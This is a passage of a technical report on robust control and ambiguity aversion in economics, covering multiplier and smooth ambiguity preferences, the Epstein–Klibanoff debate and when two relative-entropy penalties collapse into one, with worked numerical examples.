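The formula for q̃ holds only if θ is greater than qc². Each extra unit of v² adds ½qc² to the cost and subtracts a penalty of ½θ from the opponent's payoff. If θ is below qc², the opponent can raise its payoff without limit by choosing larger shifts, so the worst-case cost is infinite whatever the controller does. The average of exp(cost/θ) in the exponential version is then infinite too. In the example the threshold is θ = 1. As θ falls towards 1, the rule approaches u = −x, which cancels the whole predicted deviation.

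With more periods, the problem breaks down at higher values of θ. Suppose the controller's loss includes the state and the action in each of two periods. For θ = 1.5, solving the second period adds 0.75 to the weight on the state at the end of the first, which becomes 1.75. This exceeds θ, so the problem breaks down, although the same θ gave a sensible rule for one period. As the number of periods grows, the smallest workable θ rises to 2.

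That limit is the H-infinity bound. Whenever the game has a finite value and the system starts on target, the total energy out is at most θ times the energy in, whatever the disturbances. The smallest workable θ is therefore the smallest worst-case ratio that any rule can guarantee (the square of the H-infinity norm). Under u = −x, a disturbance of size 1 moves the state by 1, and the controller takes an action of size 1 to return it to zero, so two units of energy come out for each unit that goes in. The rule that is best over a long horizon when there is no doubt about the model, about −0.62x, responds less strongly and gives a lower average loss. But if the same disturbance of size 1 arrives every period, the state settles at about 1.62 and the action at −1, and the ratio is about 3.6.

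Standard LQG control and H-infinity control are therefore the two ends of one scale. θ is infinite in LQG control and at its smallest workable value, the breakdown point, in H-infinity control. The breakdown point depends on the costs and the shocks, so it does not indicate how much doubt is reasonable. Because it differs between problems, θ = 3 may represent mild doubt in one problem and be too low to be workable in another.

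### When doubt makes a controller act less

Distrust of a model can lead a policymaker to act on it more forcefully, but the economist William Brainard found a reason to act less forcefully in a 1967 model that Barlevy (2010) reviews in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. A policymaker wants to cancel a disturbance x with an instrument whose effect per unit has mean k and variance σ². Using the instrument more adds variance to the outcome, so the policymaker holds back. The expected squared error is smallest when the policymaker uses k·x/(k² + σ²) units. With k = 1 and σ² = 0.5, this cancels only two thirds of the disturbance on average.

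Barlevy applies the minimax criterion to Brainard's problem and shows that robustness does not in itself cause aggressive policy. Some readers had concluded that it does, because early studies of robust monetary policy mostly found more aggressive rules. In Brainard's problem, if the policymaker knows only that the effect per unit lies between 0.5 and 2, the robust policy uses 0.8x units, compared with x units when the effect is known to be 1. If the effect could be positive or negative, the robust policy is to do nothing.

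In the scalar game, the best response depends on what the opponent may change. So far the opponent's shift could grow with the state, which makes deviations more persistent and early action more valuable. Suppose instead that the shift can be at most half the size of the action. This is the same as not knowing where b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The worst case is b = 0.5, where the action has the least effect. The best response is then −0.4x, which is weaker than the −0.5x of a controller with no doubt about the model. Petersen's general formulas show the same effect, because errors that grow with the action add to the effective penalty on acting.

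The aggressive result does not require worst-case thinking. Barlevy considers a policymaker who does not know how persistent a disturbance is and must commit to one fixed response. The robust response is stronger than the one for the middle of the possible range, but so is the response of a policymaker who gives equal weight to equal errors in either direction and minimises the average loss. Persistent misses accumulate, so underestimating persistence causes larger losses than overestimating it.

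A forceful rule is also weak evidence that the controller has doubts. Hansen and Sargent work out the savings rule of a consumer who distrusts a forecast of future income. With numbers fitted to postwar American data, doubt raises saving by exactly as much as an increase in the discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995 would for a consumer who fully trusts the forecast. An economist who saw only income and spending could not tell doubt from patience, although the doubtful consumer and the patient one would value risky assets differently.

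### Does minimax design guard against implausible models?

Lars Svensson objected in 2007 that if one assigned probabilities to the models, the worst ones might prove very improbable, so that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". Barlevy replies that the policymaker turned to the minimax criterion because no probabilities were available, and without them nobody can say that the worst case is unlikely. Barlevy adds that a rule that is best in the worst case is usually close to best in similar cases.

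The first reply seems too strong. People who cannot assign a probability to a model can often still tell that it is far-fetched, and Barlevy's version of Brainard's problem shows what can go wrong. If the effect of the instrument lies between 0.01 and 2, the robust policy cancels nearly the whole disturbance, but if the lower limit is −0.01, it does nothing. The two policies perform almost equally in the worst case but very differently for other values of the effect, and a tiny change in the lower limit determines which one is chosen.

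A penalty avoids that jump, but relative entropy still does not measure whether a model makes economic or physical sense. Giordani and Söderlind point out that θ is the only extra number the method needs, which is convenient unless the controller has one specific error in mind. As a safeguard, Hansen and Sargent choose θ so that the available data could not easily rule out the worst-case model.

The economist Christopher Sims objected that minimax policies violate the sure-thing principle and that policymakers should assign subjective probabilities instead. Barlevy answers that accepting the principle is a matter of taste. A more direct answer for multiplier preferences is that they satisfy the principle under Strzalecki's axioms. The objection does apply to the version with a fixed entropy budget.

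Sims also suggested working out what beliefs would justify a robust rule and asking whether they are reasonable, a use of such rules that even critics can accept. In the scalar example, a central bank that finds a = 1.2 believable has a reason to use −0.6x. If it would dismiss a = 1.5, then θ = 1.5 is too low. This check seems more useful than arguing about worst cases in general, because it replaces an abstract penalty with a claim about the system that specialists can judge.

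Leonard Savage thought the minimax rule too pessimistic and proposed minimising the largest regret, the gap between a policy's cost and the lowest cost possible had the true model been known. If a can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, minimising the largest cost gives −0.75x, because the cost is high under every rule when a = 1.5. Minimising the largest regret gives −0.5x, the same as with no doubt about a, because regret excludes the cost that no rule could have avoided. In *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, Al Taha and Bitar (2025) apply this idea to linear-quadratic control when the controller knows the mean and covariance of the noise only approximately. They reduce the problem to a convex optimisation that computers can solve efficiently.

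### Recent results on entropy budgets

Much recent work gives the opponent a fixed budget instead of a penalty and lets the controller observe the state only through noisy measurements. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that for relative entropy and several other measures of distance, the best rule is still linear in the measurements and the worst-case noise is still normally distributed. This was not obvious, because the budget allows distributions of any shape.

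The worst case differs from the one in the scalar game. Taşkesen and colleagues' opponent must choose the noise distribution in advance, without responding to the state. The controller could anticipate and cancel any fixed shift in the mean, so the opponent leaves the mean at zero and increases the variances instead. If the controller observes the state exactly, the larger variances don't change its rule, because the ordinary rule does not depend on the variance. If measurements are noisy, they change how much weight the controller gives each new measurement. In their experiments, the robust rule greatly reduced worst-case costs and performed almost as well as the ordinary rule when the nominal distribution was correct.

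That loss is small partly because the opponent can only choose noise in advance. A wrong value of a produces errors that depend on the state, which such noise cannot reproduce, so a controller who worries about the dynamics needs a different set of models. Fochesato and colleagues study both kinds of set. When the opponent chooses zero-mean noise in advance, with a separate entropy budget for each period, they too find a linear rule and normal noise, and they give an algorithm that converges to the solution. They then let the budget grow with the state and the action, which allows for errors in the system itself. In this case they solve a penalised problem at each step, and with all constants at 1 their formula gives the same −0.6x and −0.75x as above. They adjust the penalties to fit the budgets, because with a penalty fixed in advance the worst-case model may lie outside the set the controller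 meant to guard against. Their method for this harder problem is only approximate.

An entropy budget can also guard against errors that the controller isn't worried about. Petersen gives an example in which the cost is half the square of a single normal shock with variance 1, so the expected cost is 0.5. If the only possible error is a shift in the mean of at most 1, the worst-case expected cost is 1. An entropy budget of 0.5 is just large enough to include all of those shifts, but it also allows a higher variance, which raises the worst-case expected cost to 1.57.

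Other measures of distance change which errors count as small. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The solution to the game between an engineer and a "Devil" is again a linear rule and normal noise. Unlike relative entropy, Wasserstein distance stays finite when a model allows outcomes that the reference model rules out, so it suits a controller whose reference distribution comes directly from a limited set of past observations.

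## Smooth ambiguity preferences: averaging over models with a concave function

A penalty on departures from q suits someone with a single reference model. But the trader has two estimates of the chance of a turbulent month, 40% and 60%, and may have some idea how far to trust each. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses such judgements. Under smooth ambiguity preferences, an act f has the value

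V(f) = Σ μ(p)·φ( Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) )

The inner sum runs over the states s and the outer sum over the candidate models p. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the expected utility of f under each candidate model.
2. Transform each expected utility with an increasing function φ.
3. Average the results, using the second-order prior μ as weights.

The function u describes the decision maker's attitude to known odds. The weights μ describe beliefs about which model is right, and φ describes the attitude to not knowing which model is right. If φ is concave, a model under which the act does worse lowers the average by more than an equally weighted model under which it does better by the same amount raises it.

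### An urn with two possible compositions

Suppose that the balls in an urn are either 30% or 70% red, with the rest black, and that the decision maker gives the two compositions equal weight. A bet yields 1 util if a ball drawn from the urn is red and 0 if it is black. Let φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ), with ξ = 0.2.

The bet's expected utility is 0.3 under one composition and 0.7 under the other. The function φ turns these into −0.223 and −0.030, which average −0.127. Applying the inverse of φ converts this average back into utils, which gives −0.2·ln 0.127 = 0.413. The predictive distribution gives red a probability of 50%, so without ambiguity aversion the bet would be worth 0.5, the same as for an urn known to be half red. The ambiguity premium is the difference, 0.5 − 0.413 = 0.087.

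A bet on black is also worth 0.413, because it has the same two expected utilities in the opposite order. An equal mixture of the two bets has an expected utility of 0.5 under either composition, so the concavity of φ does not lower its value, which is also 0.5. The rule therefore reproduces both Ellsberg's preference for the known urn and Schmeidler's preference for mixtures.

### What determines the premium

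Let B be the between-model variance, here the variance of expected utility across the candidate models with the weights μ. If the models do not differ much, expanding φ around the average expected utility m gives

ambiguity premium ≈ ½·[ −φ″(m)/φ′(m) ]·B

Klibanoff and colleagues call the ratio in brackets the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. For the exponential φ it equals 1/ξ everywhere, so the premium is roughly B/(2ξ). A large ξ therefore means little ambiguity aversion, just as a large θ means little distrust. (The exponential φ also amounts to a relative entropy penalty on changing the weights μ.)

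In the urn example B is 0.04, and the formula gives a premium of 0.1, while the exact value is 0.087. The within-model variance W is 0.21, more than five times B, but it has no effect on the premium because u already captures the decision maker's attitude to that part of the uncertainty.

The gap between the two variances is even wider for the trader. The unhedged position has an expected payoff of $8,000 under one model and −$8,000 under the other, and this difference accounts for only 4% of its total variance. The full hedge costs $2,000 under both models. With equal weights on the models, the trader buys the hedge once ξ falls below about $15,300.

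The value of the bet on red depends on ξ as follows:

| ξ | Value of the bet | Mean minus B/(2ξ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 0.2 | 0.413 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.307 | −1.500 |

If φ is linear, the rule reduces to expected utility under the predictive distribution. As φ becomes more and more concave, the value approaches 0.3, the bet's expected utility under the worse composition. In the limit, the decision maker has maxmin preferences over the models with positive weight under μ.

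The weights on the models no longer matter in that limit. Suppose the decision maker gives the 30% composition a weight of only 1%. With ξ = 0.2, the bet on red is worth 0.688, close to its average expected utility of 0.696, but its maxmin value is still 0.3.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), the working-paper version of the same article, give another example of what maxmin preferences ignore. There are four states and four equally weighted models, each of which gives one state a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. One act pays 1, 2, 3 and 4 utils in the four states, and the other pays 1, 1, 4 and 4. The first has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under the four models, while the second has 1.6 under two of them and 3.4 under the other two. The maxmin rule ranks the acts equally because both have a worst case of 1.6. Anyone with a strictly concave φ prefers the first,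 because its expected utility depends less on which model is right.

The two rules also differ when the stakes are small. If the bet on red pays 0.1 utils instead of 1, the smooth premium falls to 0.001, or 1% of the prize, while the maxmin premium is 0.02, still 20% of the prize. They differ because a smooth φ is almost straight over a short range, whereas the maxmin rule has a kink where the worst-case model changes. Someone with smooth preferences therefore hardly reacts to ambiguity about a very small exposure.

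Adding the same number of utils to every payoff is sure to leave rankings unchanged only if φ is exponential or linear, as in Strzalecki's proof. With φ(x) = ln x, ambiguity aversion declines as the person becomes better off. Take a 1-util bet that wins with probability 18% under both of two equally weighted models, and another that wins with probability 10% under one and 30% under the other. A person with this φ values the first bet at 0.18 utils and the second at 0.173, and so prefers the first. If both bets come with an extra 50 utils, the person prefers the second, which has a higher average chance of winning (20%).

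### Bets on which model is right

The formula has a unique φ and μ only if choices can reveal them. Klibanoff and colleagues get the necessary evidence from bets on the models themselves. Their representation rests on three axioms:

- The person ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility, with the utility function u.
- The person ranks bets on which model is right by expected utility as well, with the probabilities μ and a utility function v that may differ from u.
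- The person treats an act f as equivalent to a bet on the models that pays c(p) if model p is right, where c(p) is the sure amount the person considers as good as f when the odds are known to be p.

The utility u(c(p)) equals the expected utility of f under p, and the last two axioms together imply that the person ranks f by Σ μ(p)·v(c(p)). Writing φ(x) for v(u⁻¹(x)) gives V(f). So φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, meaning the person is more averse to risk about which model is right than to risk in a lottery. For example, a manager who consults several experts may give one of them a 20% chance of being the best informed, but act more cautiously on that guess than on a known 20% chance.

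A further axiom requires u and v to stay the same when the person's information changes which models are relevant. An economist can then vary the information while holding the attitude fixed, or the reverse. Maxmin preferences do not allow this, because a trader who uses a larger set C than another could have poorer information, greater caution or both.

Hardly anyone trades bets on probability models, so this evidence is hard to collect. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest using observable events that correspond to models, such as "expert A is the best informed". *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) also starts from a preference over such bets and expresses maxmin, variational and smooth preferences in terms of it.

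### Other two-stage models

Klibanoff and colleagues credit the basic idea to Uzi Segal, who in 1987 proposed that people have a second-order prior but do not combine it with the models into a single distribution. Segal's decision maker departs from expected utility even when the odds are known, and this departure produces the reaction to ambiguity, though not necessarily aversion. Evren (2017) shows that any such departure, with a suitable second-order prior over three states, leads either to Ellsberg's choices or to the opposite ones. Only one subclass of Segal's model predicts ambiguity aversion regardless of the prior.

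Nau, and separately Ergin and Gul, divide uncertainty by its source. In the urn example, the composition would be one source and the draw another, and a person may dislike risk from one more than from the other. A special case of Ergin and Gul's model gives essentially the smooth formula. Nau also lets the utility of money depend on the state, so the model does not uniquely separate beliefs from tastes. Neilson's model applies φ directly to the utility in each state, with no inner average. Its preferences are the second-order expected utility preferences in Strzalecki's proof.

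Seo derived the smooth formula in 2009 without using bets on models. In Seo's version, a person can be averse to ambiguity only if they also treat a two-stage lottery with known odds differently from the equivalent one-stage lottery. Many people do treat them differently, but this looks like an arithmetic mistake, whereas preferring known odds is at least defensible.

### Recovering the models from ordinary choices

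Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the models from a person's ranking of ordinary acts. They assume that the models are identifiable, meaning that the state, once known in full, reveals which model was right. In the urn example, a state would record both the colour of the ball and the composition of the urn, which anyone can check afterwards by emptying it. With an endless series of independent draws from the same urn, the long-run frequency of red reveals the composition.

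The method is to find events that satisfy the sure-thing principle, such as "the urn is 70% red." The value of any act is ½·φ(its expected utility at 30% red) + ½·φ(its expected utility at 70% red), so if two acts pay the same at 30%, those payoffs cannot affect their ranking. "The ball is red" generally does not satisfy the principle, because payoffs on red and on black combine inside φ. An observer who finds out which events satisfy the principle learns what missing information makes the person cautious.

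Denti and Pomatto's main axiom connects these events to hedging. If a person prefers f to g conditional on every such event, then mixing both acts in the same proportion with any third act must not reverse the preference. The bets on red and black do not meet this condition, because red is better at 70% and black at 30%, so the axiom allows a mixture of them to be valuable. The axiom and five more standard ones hold exactly when the person has smooth preferences with identifiable models (the theorem requires a continuum of models, not just two). Choices then determine μ uniquely, and u and φ up to scale and starting point. If φ is linear, however, choices reveal only the predictive distribution.

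Denti and Pomatto also show that the same preferences have the form

V(f) = E[ φ( E[ u(f) | T ] ) ]

where both expectations use the predictive distribution and T is the missing information. In this form the person has a single forecast, a 50% chance of red, but is uneasy about acting on it without knowing the composition. This seems closer to how a forecaster would describe the situation than a list of models with weights.

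This foundation needs no unusual bets, but it requires the decision maker to know what facts would resolve the ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto acknowledge that a policymaker facing an unfamiliar problem such as climate change may have no idea what those facts are. The trader is somewhat better placed, because a long enough price record would show which of the two volatility models was right, provided one of them was right and stayed right. If neither is right, φ does not protect the trader against models other than those two.

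### Epstein's two scenarios

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argued that φ and μ do not separate attitudes from beliefs when the same person moves from one situation to another. In one of Epstein's thought experiments, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 have the label r and the other 60 have the label b or g in unknown proportion. A ball drawn from this label urn decides the contents of a colour urn with three balls:

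| Label drawn | Contents of the colour urn |
|---|---|
| r | one red, one blue, one green |
| b | one red, two blue |
| g | one red, two green |

The person then bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the colour urn. A second scenario is the same, except that the person also learns that at least 20 balls are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. This information reduces the ambiguity, so a bet on blue should be worth more than in the first scenario.

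Epstein takes the three possible contents of the colour urn as the candidate models. One third of the labels are r, and b and g are symmetric, so each model has a weight of one third in both scenarios. If φ is also the same in both, so is the value of a bet on blue (0.179 with ξ = 0.2 and a prize of 1 util). Only a change in φ can produce the expected improvement, and then φ reflects the person's information as well as their attitude.

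This matters outside the laboratory because economists have used choices between urns to decide what φ is reasonable in models of share prices. Epstein saw no justification for doing so.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's three models cannot represent what the person learns about the label urn. They make each composition of that urn a model and treat the label as a random draw from it. To keep the numbers small, they use six balls, of which two are r. The number of b balls can then be anything from four to zero, which gives blue a probability of 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 or 1/9. Learning that the urn contains at least one b and one g rules out 5/9 and 1/9, which changes only μ. With ξ = 0.2 and equal weights on the compositions possible in each scenario, the value of the bet on blue rises from 0.275 to 0.313, while a bet on red is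 worth 0.333 in both.

Epstein had anticipated a larger state space and objected that it would make the axiom about bets on models impossible to refute, since a modeller could always reclassify an awkward bet as an ordinary act. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the information people receive determines which states are needed, and that an experimenter can specify those states before seeing any choices, which makes the axiom testable with two physical urns.

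They also disagree about what happens when the odds become known. Suppose the person learns that a fair coin decided between the 30% and 70% compositions in the earlier urn. On Epstein's reading, μ still puts one half on each composition, so the bet on red is still worth 0.413 even though its chance of winning is now known to be 50%. That would be the same mistake with two-stage lotteries as in Seo's model. Klibanoff and colleagues instead add the coin to the description of the problem. This leaves only one model, in which red has a probability of 50%, so the bet is worth 0.5.

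### What remains in dispute

The reply succeeds against the example, because a description that leaves out the information cannot be expected to reflect it. But it does not fully restore the practice that Epstein criticised. With the same φ and the same information, the bet on blue is worth 0.179 if the label counts as ambiguous and 0.275 if only the composition of the label urn does. An economist who observed a value of 0.275 and used Epstein's three models would estimate ξ at about 0.62 instead of 0.2. An estimate of φ from one setting can therefore be used in another only if the economist separates risk from ambiguity in the same way in both. That is easy enough with urns, but there is no obvious way to do it for share prices.

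Epstein and Klibanoff and colleagues also disagree about whether mixing bets on independent urns is a useful hedge. Suppose there are two urns, each either 30% or 70% red, and different people filled them independently. Under the smooth rule with ξ = 0.2, a half-and-half mixture of a bet on red from each is worth 0.452, against 0.413 for either bet alone, because both urns are less likely to be unfavourable than one. Under the maxmin rule, the mixture and the single bets are all worth 0.3. Epstein found it natural that mixing should add no value, since neither bet offsets the other, but accepted that the question was empirical. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the mixture to diversifying across independent risks and cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer it. Their view seems more plausible for a trader with many positions,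 who would hardly expect every volatility model to fail at once.

In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido in which ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off, which is inconsistent with an exponential φ. People's attitude to ambiguity (φ) could have changed, or how plausible they find each model (μ), or both. Ozbek lets φ and μ vary with how good the act is overall and describes choices that would separate the two. Moving utility between states within the same model reveals that model's probabilities, while compensating a loss under one model with a gain under another reveals the weights on the models and the local shape of φ. The method requires at least three models that the person's choices can tell apart, so an urn with two possible compositions would not be enough.

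## How the two kinds of preference are related

Smooth ambiguity preferences do not involve an imaginary opponent, but with an exponential φ they are multiplier preferences in another form. The opponent changes the weights on the candidate models instead of the probabilities of the states. Let q now stand for any candidate model, U(q) for the expected utility of an act under q, and ν for the weights that the opponent puts in place of μ. Then

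−ξ·ln Σ μ(q)·exp(−U(q)/ξ) = min over ν of [ Σ ν(q)·U(q) + ξ·R(ν‖μ) ]

The left side is the smooth value, converted back into utils. The equality is the Donsker–Varadhan formula again, applied to models instead of states. For the bet on red, suppose the urn is either 30% or 70% red, with equal weights, and ξ = 0.2. The opponent raises the weight on the 30% composition from 50% to 88%, which lowers the bet's expected utility to about 0.35. Adding the penalty gives 0.413, the same value as we get using φ.

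### Changing the weights or changing everything

In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, Hansen and Miao (2018) compare two problems with the same baseline, in which a model is drawn with weights μ and an outcome is then drawn from that model. If the opponent can change only the weights, the solution is the formula above. If the opponent can change the whole joint distribution of model and outcome, and incurs a penalty for its relative entropy to the baseline, the result is an ordinary multiplier problem with the predictive distribution as the reference model. The opponent then tilts the outcome probabilities but leaves the probability of each model given the outcome unchanged.

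With a penalty parameter of 0.2, the bet on red is worth 0.413 if the opponent can change only the weights, but 0.137 if the opponent can also distort the draw. In the second case, the worst-case chance of red is below 1%. The opponent lowers it this far mainly by distorting the draw, and raises the weight on the 30% composition only to 70%.

Hansen and Miao suggest that doubt about the weights already covers many forms of doubt about the models, which would justify leaving the models themselves unchanged. How much it covers depends on the list of models. Reweighting the trader's two models cannot move the chance of a turbulent month outside the range from 40% to 60%. A longer list covers more, but Hansen and Sargent point out in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that even a prior over an infinite-dimensional space of distributions has to give zero probability to a large part of that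 space. The opponent cannot give that part any probability by reweighting, however low the penalty.

### Structured and unstructured models

A decision maker who worries about such distributions has to take them into account without treating them like the models on the list. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) distinguish structured from unstructured models. Structured models are those that someone has a reason to propose, such as a scientific theory or a set of meaningful parameters. Unstructured models are all the other distributions. Nobody believes in any particular one, and they are used only to show what would happen if the structured models were wrong. The trader's two volatility models are structured, while a 65% chance of turbulence that no analysis supports is unstructured.

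Their main criterion charges each distribution for its distance from the nearest structured model. With Q as the set of structured models, an act has the value

V(f) = min over p of [ Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + λ·min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ]

This equals the lowest of the act's multiplier values under the structured models. If λ is $400,000, the trader's unhedged position has a multiplier value of $6,057 under the 40% model and −$9,892 under the 60% model, so its value under the criterion is −$9,892. If λ is infinite, the trader has no fear of misspecification, and the criterion reduces to the maxmin rule over Q.

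To justify this criterion, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the decision maker two rankings. A mental ranking puts f above g only if f has the higher multiplier value under every structured model. (The general version allows other distances.) This ranking often leaves pairs of acts unranked, including the unhedged position and the full hedge, which is worth −$2,000 under both models. A behavioural ranking determines actual choices, so it must rank every pair. Two axioms connect them. Under consistency, choices follow the mental ranking wherever it ranks the two acts. Under caution, the person takes a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the mental ranking places the uncertain act higher. The full hedge is a sure outcome, so caution is enough to make the trader buy it.

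They also explain why the axioms of the maxmin rule are too strong for this purpose. Under certainty independence, mixing an act and a sure outcome with another sure outcome never changes which is better. Anyone whose mental ranking obeys this axiom ignores every distribution except the structured models and their averages, and so has no fear of misspecification. Allowing for that fear requires the weaker version of the axiom that Strzalecki uses. Even then, the fear can be quite mild. With relative entropy, if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the person is still willing to bet on the first event.

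Caution produces the minimum over models. Without caution, the decision maker may combine the multiplier values in any way that respects the mental ranking, such as averaging them with a concave φ. The remaining axioms therefore permit a criterion that combines multiplier and smooth ambiguity preferences, but do not require it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues leave the full axiomatic treatment of this criterion to future work.

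### A criterion with both doubts

The combined criterion needs two penalty parameters. The decision maker first finds the multiplier value of the act under each candidate model, with parameter λ:

v(q) = −λ·ln Σ q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/λ)

The exponential φ with parameter ξ then averages these values across models:

V(f) = −ξ·ln Σ μ(q)·exp(−v(q)/ξ)

Hashidate traces this structure to a 2007 article by Hansen and Sargent about a decision maker who must infer a hidden state from data. Hansen and Sargent made one adjustment for errors in the model given the hidden state and another for errors in the estimated distribution of that state. Each adjustment had its own penalty parameter, and they noticed that the two adjustments merge when the parameters are equal, but they did not settle how to choose the parameters.

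Other criteria in this report are limiting cases of the formula. The table gives the value of the trader's unhedged position in each case, with equal weights on the two volatility models.

| λ | ξ | Criterion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | Expected utility under the predictive distribution | $0 |
| Infinite | $40,000 | Smooth ambiguity | −$795 |
| $400,000 | Infinite | Average of the multiplier values | −$1,917 |
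| $400,000 | $40,000 | Both doubts | −$2,707 |
| Infinite | Close to 0 | Maxmin over the candidate models | −$8,000 |
| $400,000 | Close to 0 | Lowest multiplier value | −$9,892 |

The full hedge costs $2,000. With these parameters, neither doubt alone would make the trader pay for it, but the two together would.

### Why equal penalties collapse the two layers

The two-stage calculation is equivalent to a single game. The opponent chooses new weights ν and, for each model q, a new distribution p_q for the outcome, and pays

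ξ·R(ν‖μ) + λ·Σ ν(q)·R(p_q‖q)

For fixed weights, the best choice of p_q brings the value under model q down to v(q). Choosing the best weights then gives V(f).

In the baseline, the probability of model q and state s together is μ(q)·q(s). In the opponent's version it is ν(q)·p_q(s). The log of their ratio splits into two parts:

ln[ ν(q)/μ(q) ] + ln[ p_q(s)/q(s) ]

Averaging this under the opponent's distribution gives the chain rule for relative entropy. The relative entropy between the two joint distributions is R(ν‖μ) + Σ ν(q)·R(p_q‖q). So if λ and ξ both equal θ, the opponent pays θ times a single relative entropy, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies to the joint distribution as a whole. Utility depends only on the state, so the sum over models turns the candidate models into their average:

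V(f) = −θ·ln Σ q̄(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ), where q̄(s) = Σ μ(q)·q(s)

The distribution q̄ is the predictive distribution, so the two-layer criterion reduces to an ordinary multiplier preference with q̄ as the reference model. This result is exact for any set of models and any weights, and it does not require a large sample.

Hashidate illustrates this with an investor who gives equal weight to two forecasts of next year's economy:

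| Forecast | Boom | Normal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average (predictive) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Each of four claims pays 1 util in certain states and nothing otherwise. With λ = ξ = 1, their values are:

| Claim pays in | Multiplier value, optimistic forecast | Multiplier value, pessimistic forecast | Two-layer value | Multiplier value, average forecast |
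|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Boom | 0.380 | 0.135 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Crash | 0.135 | 0.380 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Boom or crash | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

The last two columns always agree, so the investor can skip the separate forecasts and use their average.

Hashidate acknowledges a drawback of this convenience. If only the average matters, the investor does not care how far apart the forecasts are. The same is true of Ellsberg's urns. With λ = ξ = 0.2, a bet on red is worth 0.137 whether the urn is known to be half red or is 30% or 70% red with equal weights. Someone who distrusts the stated contents of both urns equally and has equal penalties is therefore indifferent between them, and shows none of the aversion to unknown odds that smooth ambiguity preferences were meant to capture.

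### Nothing else collapses

Hansen and Sargent's 2007 article treated equal penalties (ξ = λ) as a special case. Hashidate proves that this is the only case that gives a single relative entropy penalty, provided that the weights are not all on one model. Suppose the opponent's total penalty were θ times the relative entropy to some fixed joint distribution. The penalty is zero at the baseline, so the fixed distribution must be the baseline. If the opponent changes only the weights, the penalty is ξ·R(ν‖μ), so θ must equal ξ. If the opponent changes only the distributions within models, θ must equal λ, so ξ and λ must be equal.

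Hansen and Sargent had also remarked that any concave increasing φ could do the averaging, and chose the exponential for its link with relative entropy. Hashidate shows that the collapse leaves no choice. Fix the parameter within models at θ, and write z for the average of exp(−u/θ) under a model, so that the model's multiplier value is −θ·ln z. Suppose two models have weights m and 1 − m, and define h(z) as φ(−θ·ln z). The two-layer value then matches the multiplier value on the predictive distribution only if

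h( m·z₁ + (1 − m)·z₂ ) = m·h(z₁) + (1 − m)·h(z₂)

If this holds for all weights and acts, h must be a straight line. So φ(x) must be a·exp(−x/θ) + b with a < 0, which ranks acts exactly as −exp(−x/θ) does. The curvature of φ is therefore set by θ, the same parameter that governs distrust within each model.

The distance between models is not a free choice either. Hashidate considers the power-divergence family, which has an index γ. It includes relative entropy (γ = 1), relative entropy with the two models swapped (γ = 0) and a quadratic distance (γ = 2). For a large θ, the value of an act under a penalty from this family is approximately

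mean − variance/(2θ) + [(2 − γ)/6]·(third central moment)/θ²

The members differ in how they treat skewness. In the earlier example with θ = 10, relative entropy gives −0.59 for the position with the rare large loss and −0.35 for its mirror image, while the quadratic distance gives −0.45 for both. Only relative entropy gives the logarithm of an exponential average, which the exponential φ can undo.

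This last theorem covers only that family. Strzalecki showed earlier that other statistical distances do not lead to second-order expected utility. His result is broader but does not show where the difference first appears. Neither result covers the Wasserstein distance.

These theorems give no reason to think that people's two penalties are equal. Hashidate's example of an investor who has one forecast of their own and another from an adviser suggests that they differ. λ reflects the investor's fear that either forecast may be wrong about the market, while ξ reflects a fear about their own judgement in weighing the two. There is no obvious reason for these fears to be equally strong. This matters in applied work, where a common shortcut is to replace the candidate models with their average and apply one penalty. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain recommended this shortcut in 2020, but it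 is exact only for decision makers whose two penalties are equal.

### Apparent caution depends on the act

If λ and ξ differ, a small-stakes approximation shows what the shortcut gets wrong. Let m(q) and σ²(q) be the mean and variance of an act's utility under model q. As in any multiplier problem,

v(q) ≈ m(q) − σ²(q)/(2λ)

Averaging across models with the exponential φ subtracts the variance of v(q) across models, divided by 2ξ. To this order, the variance of v(q) is just the variance of m(q), which is the between-model variance B. The average of σ²(q) is the within-model variance W. Therefore

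V(f) ≈ mean − ½·( W/λ + B/ξ )

where the mean is taken under the predictive distribution. For the trader's unhedged position, W is 1,536 million and B is 64 million (in squared dollars). With λ = $400,000 and ξ = $40,000, the formula gives −$2,720, against an exact value of −$2,707. Although B is only 4% of the total variance, it accounts for $800 of the $2,720, because ξ is a tenth of λ.

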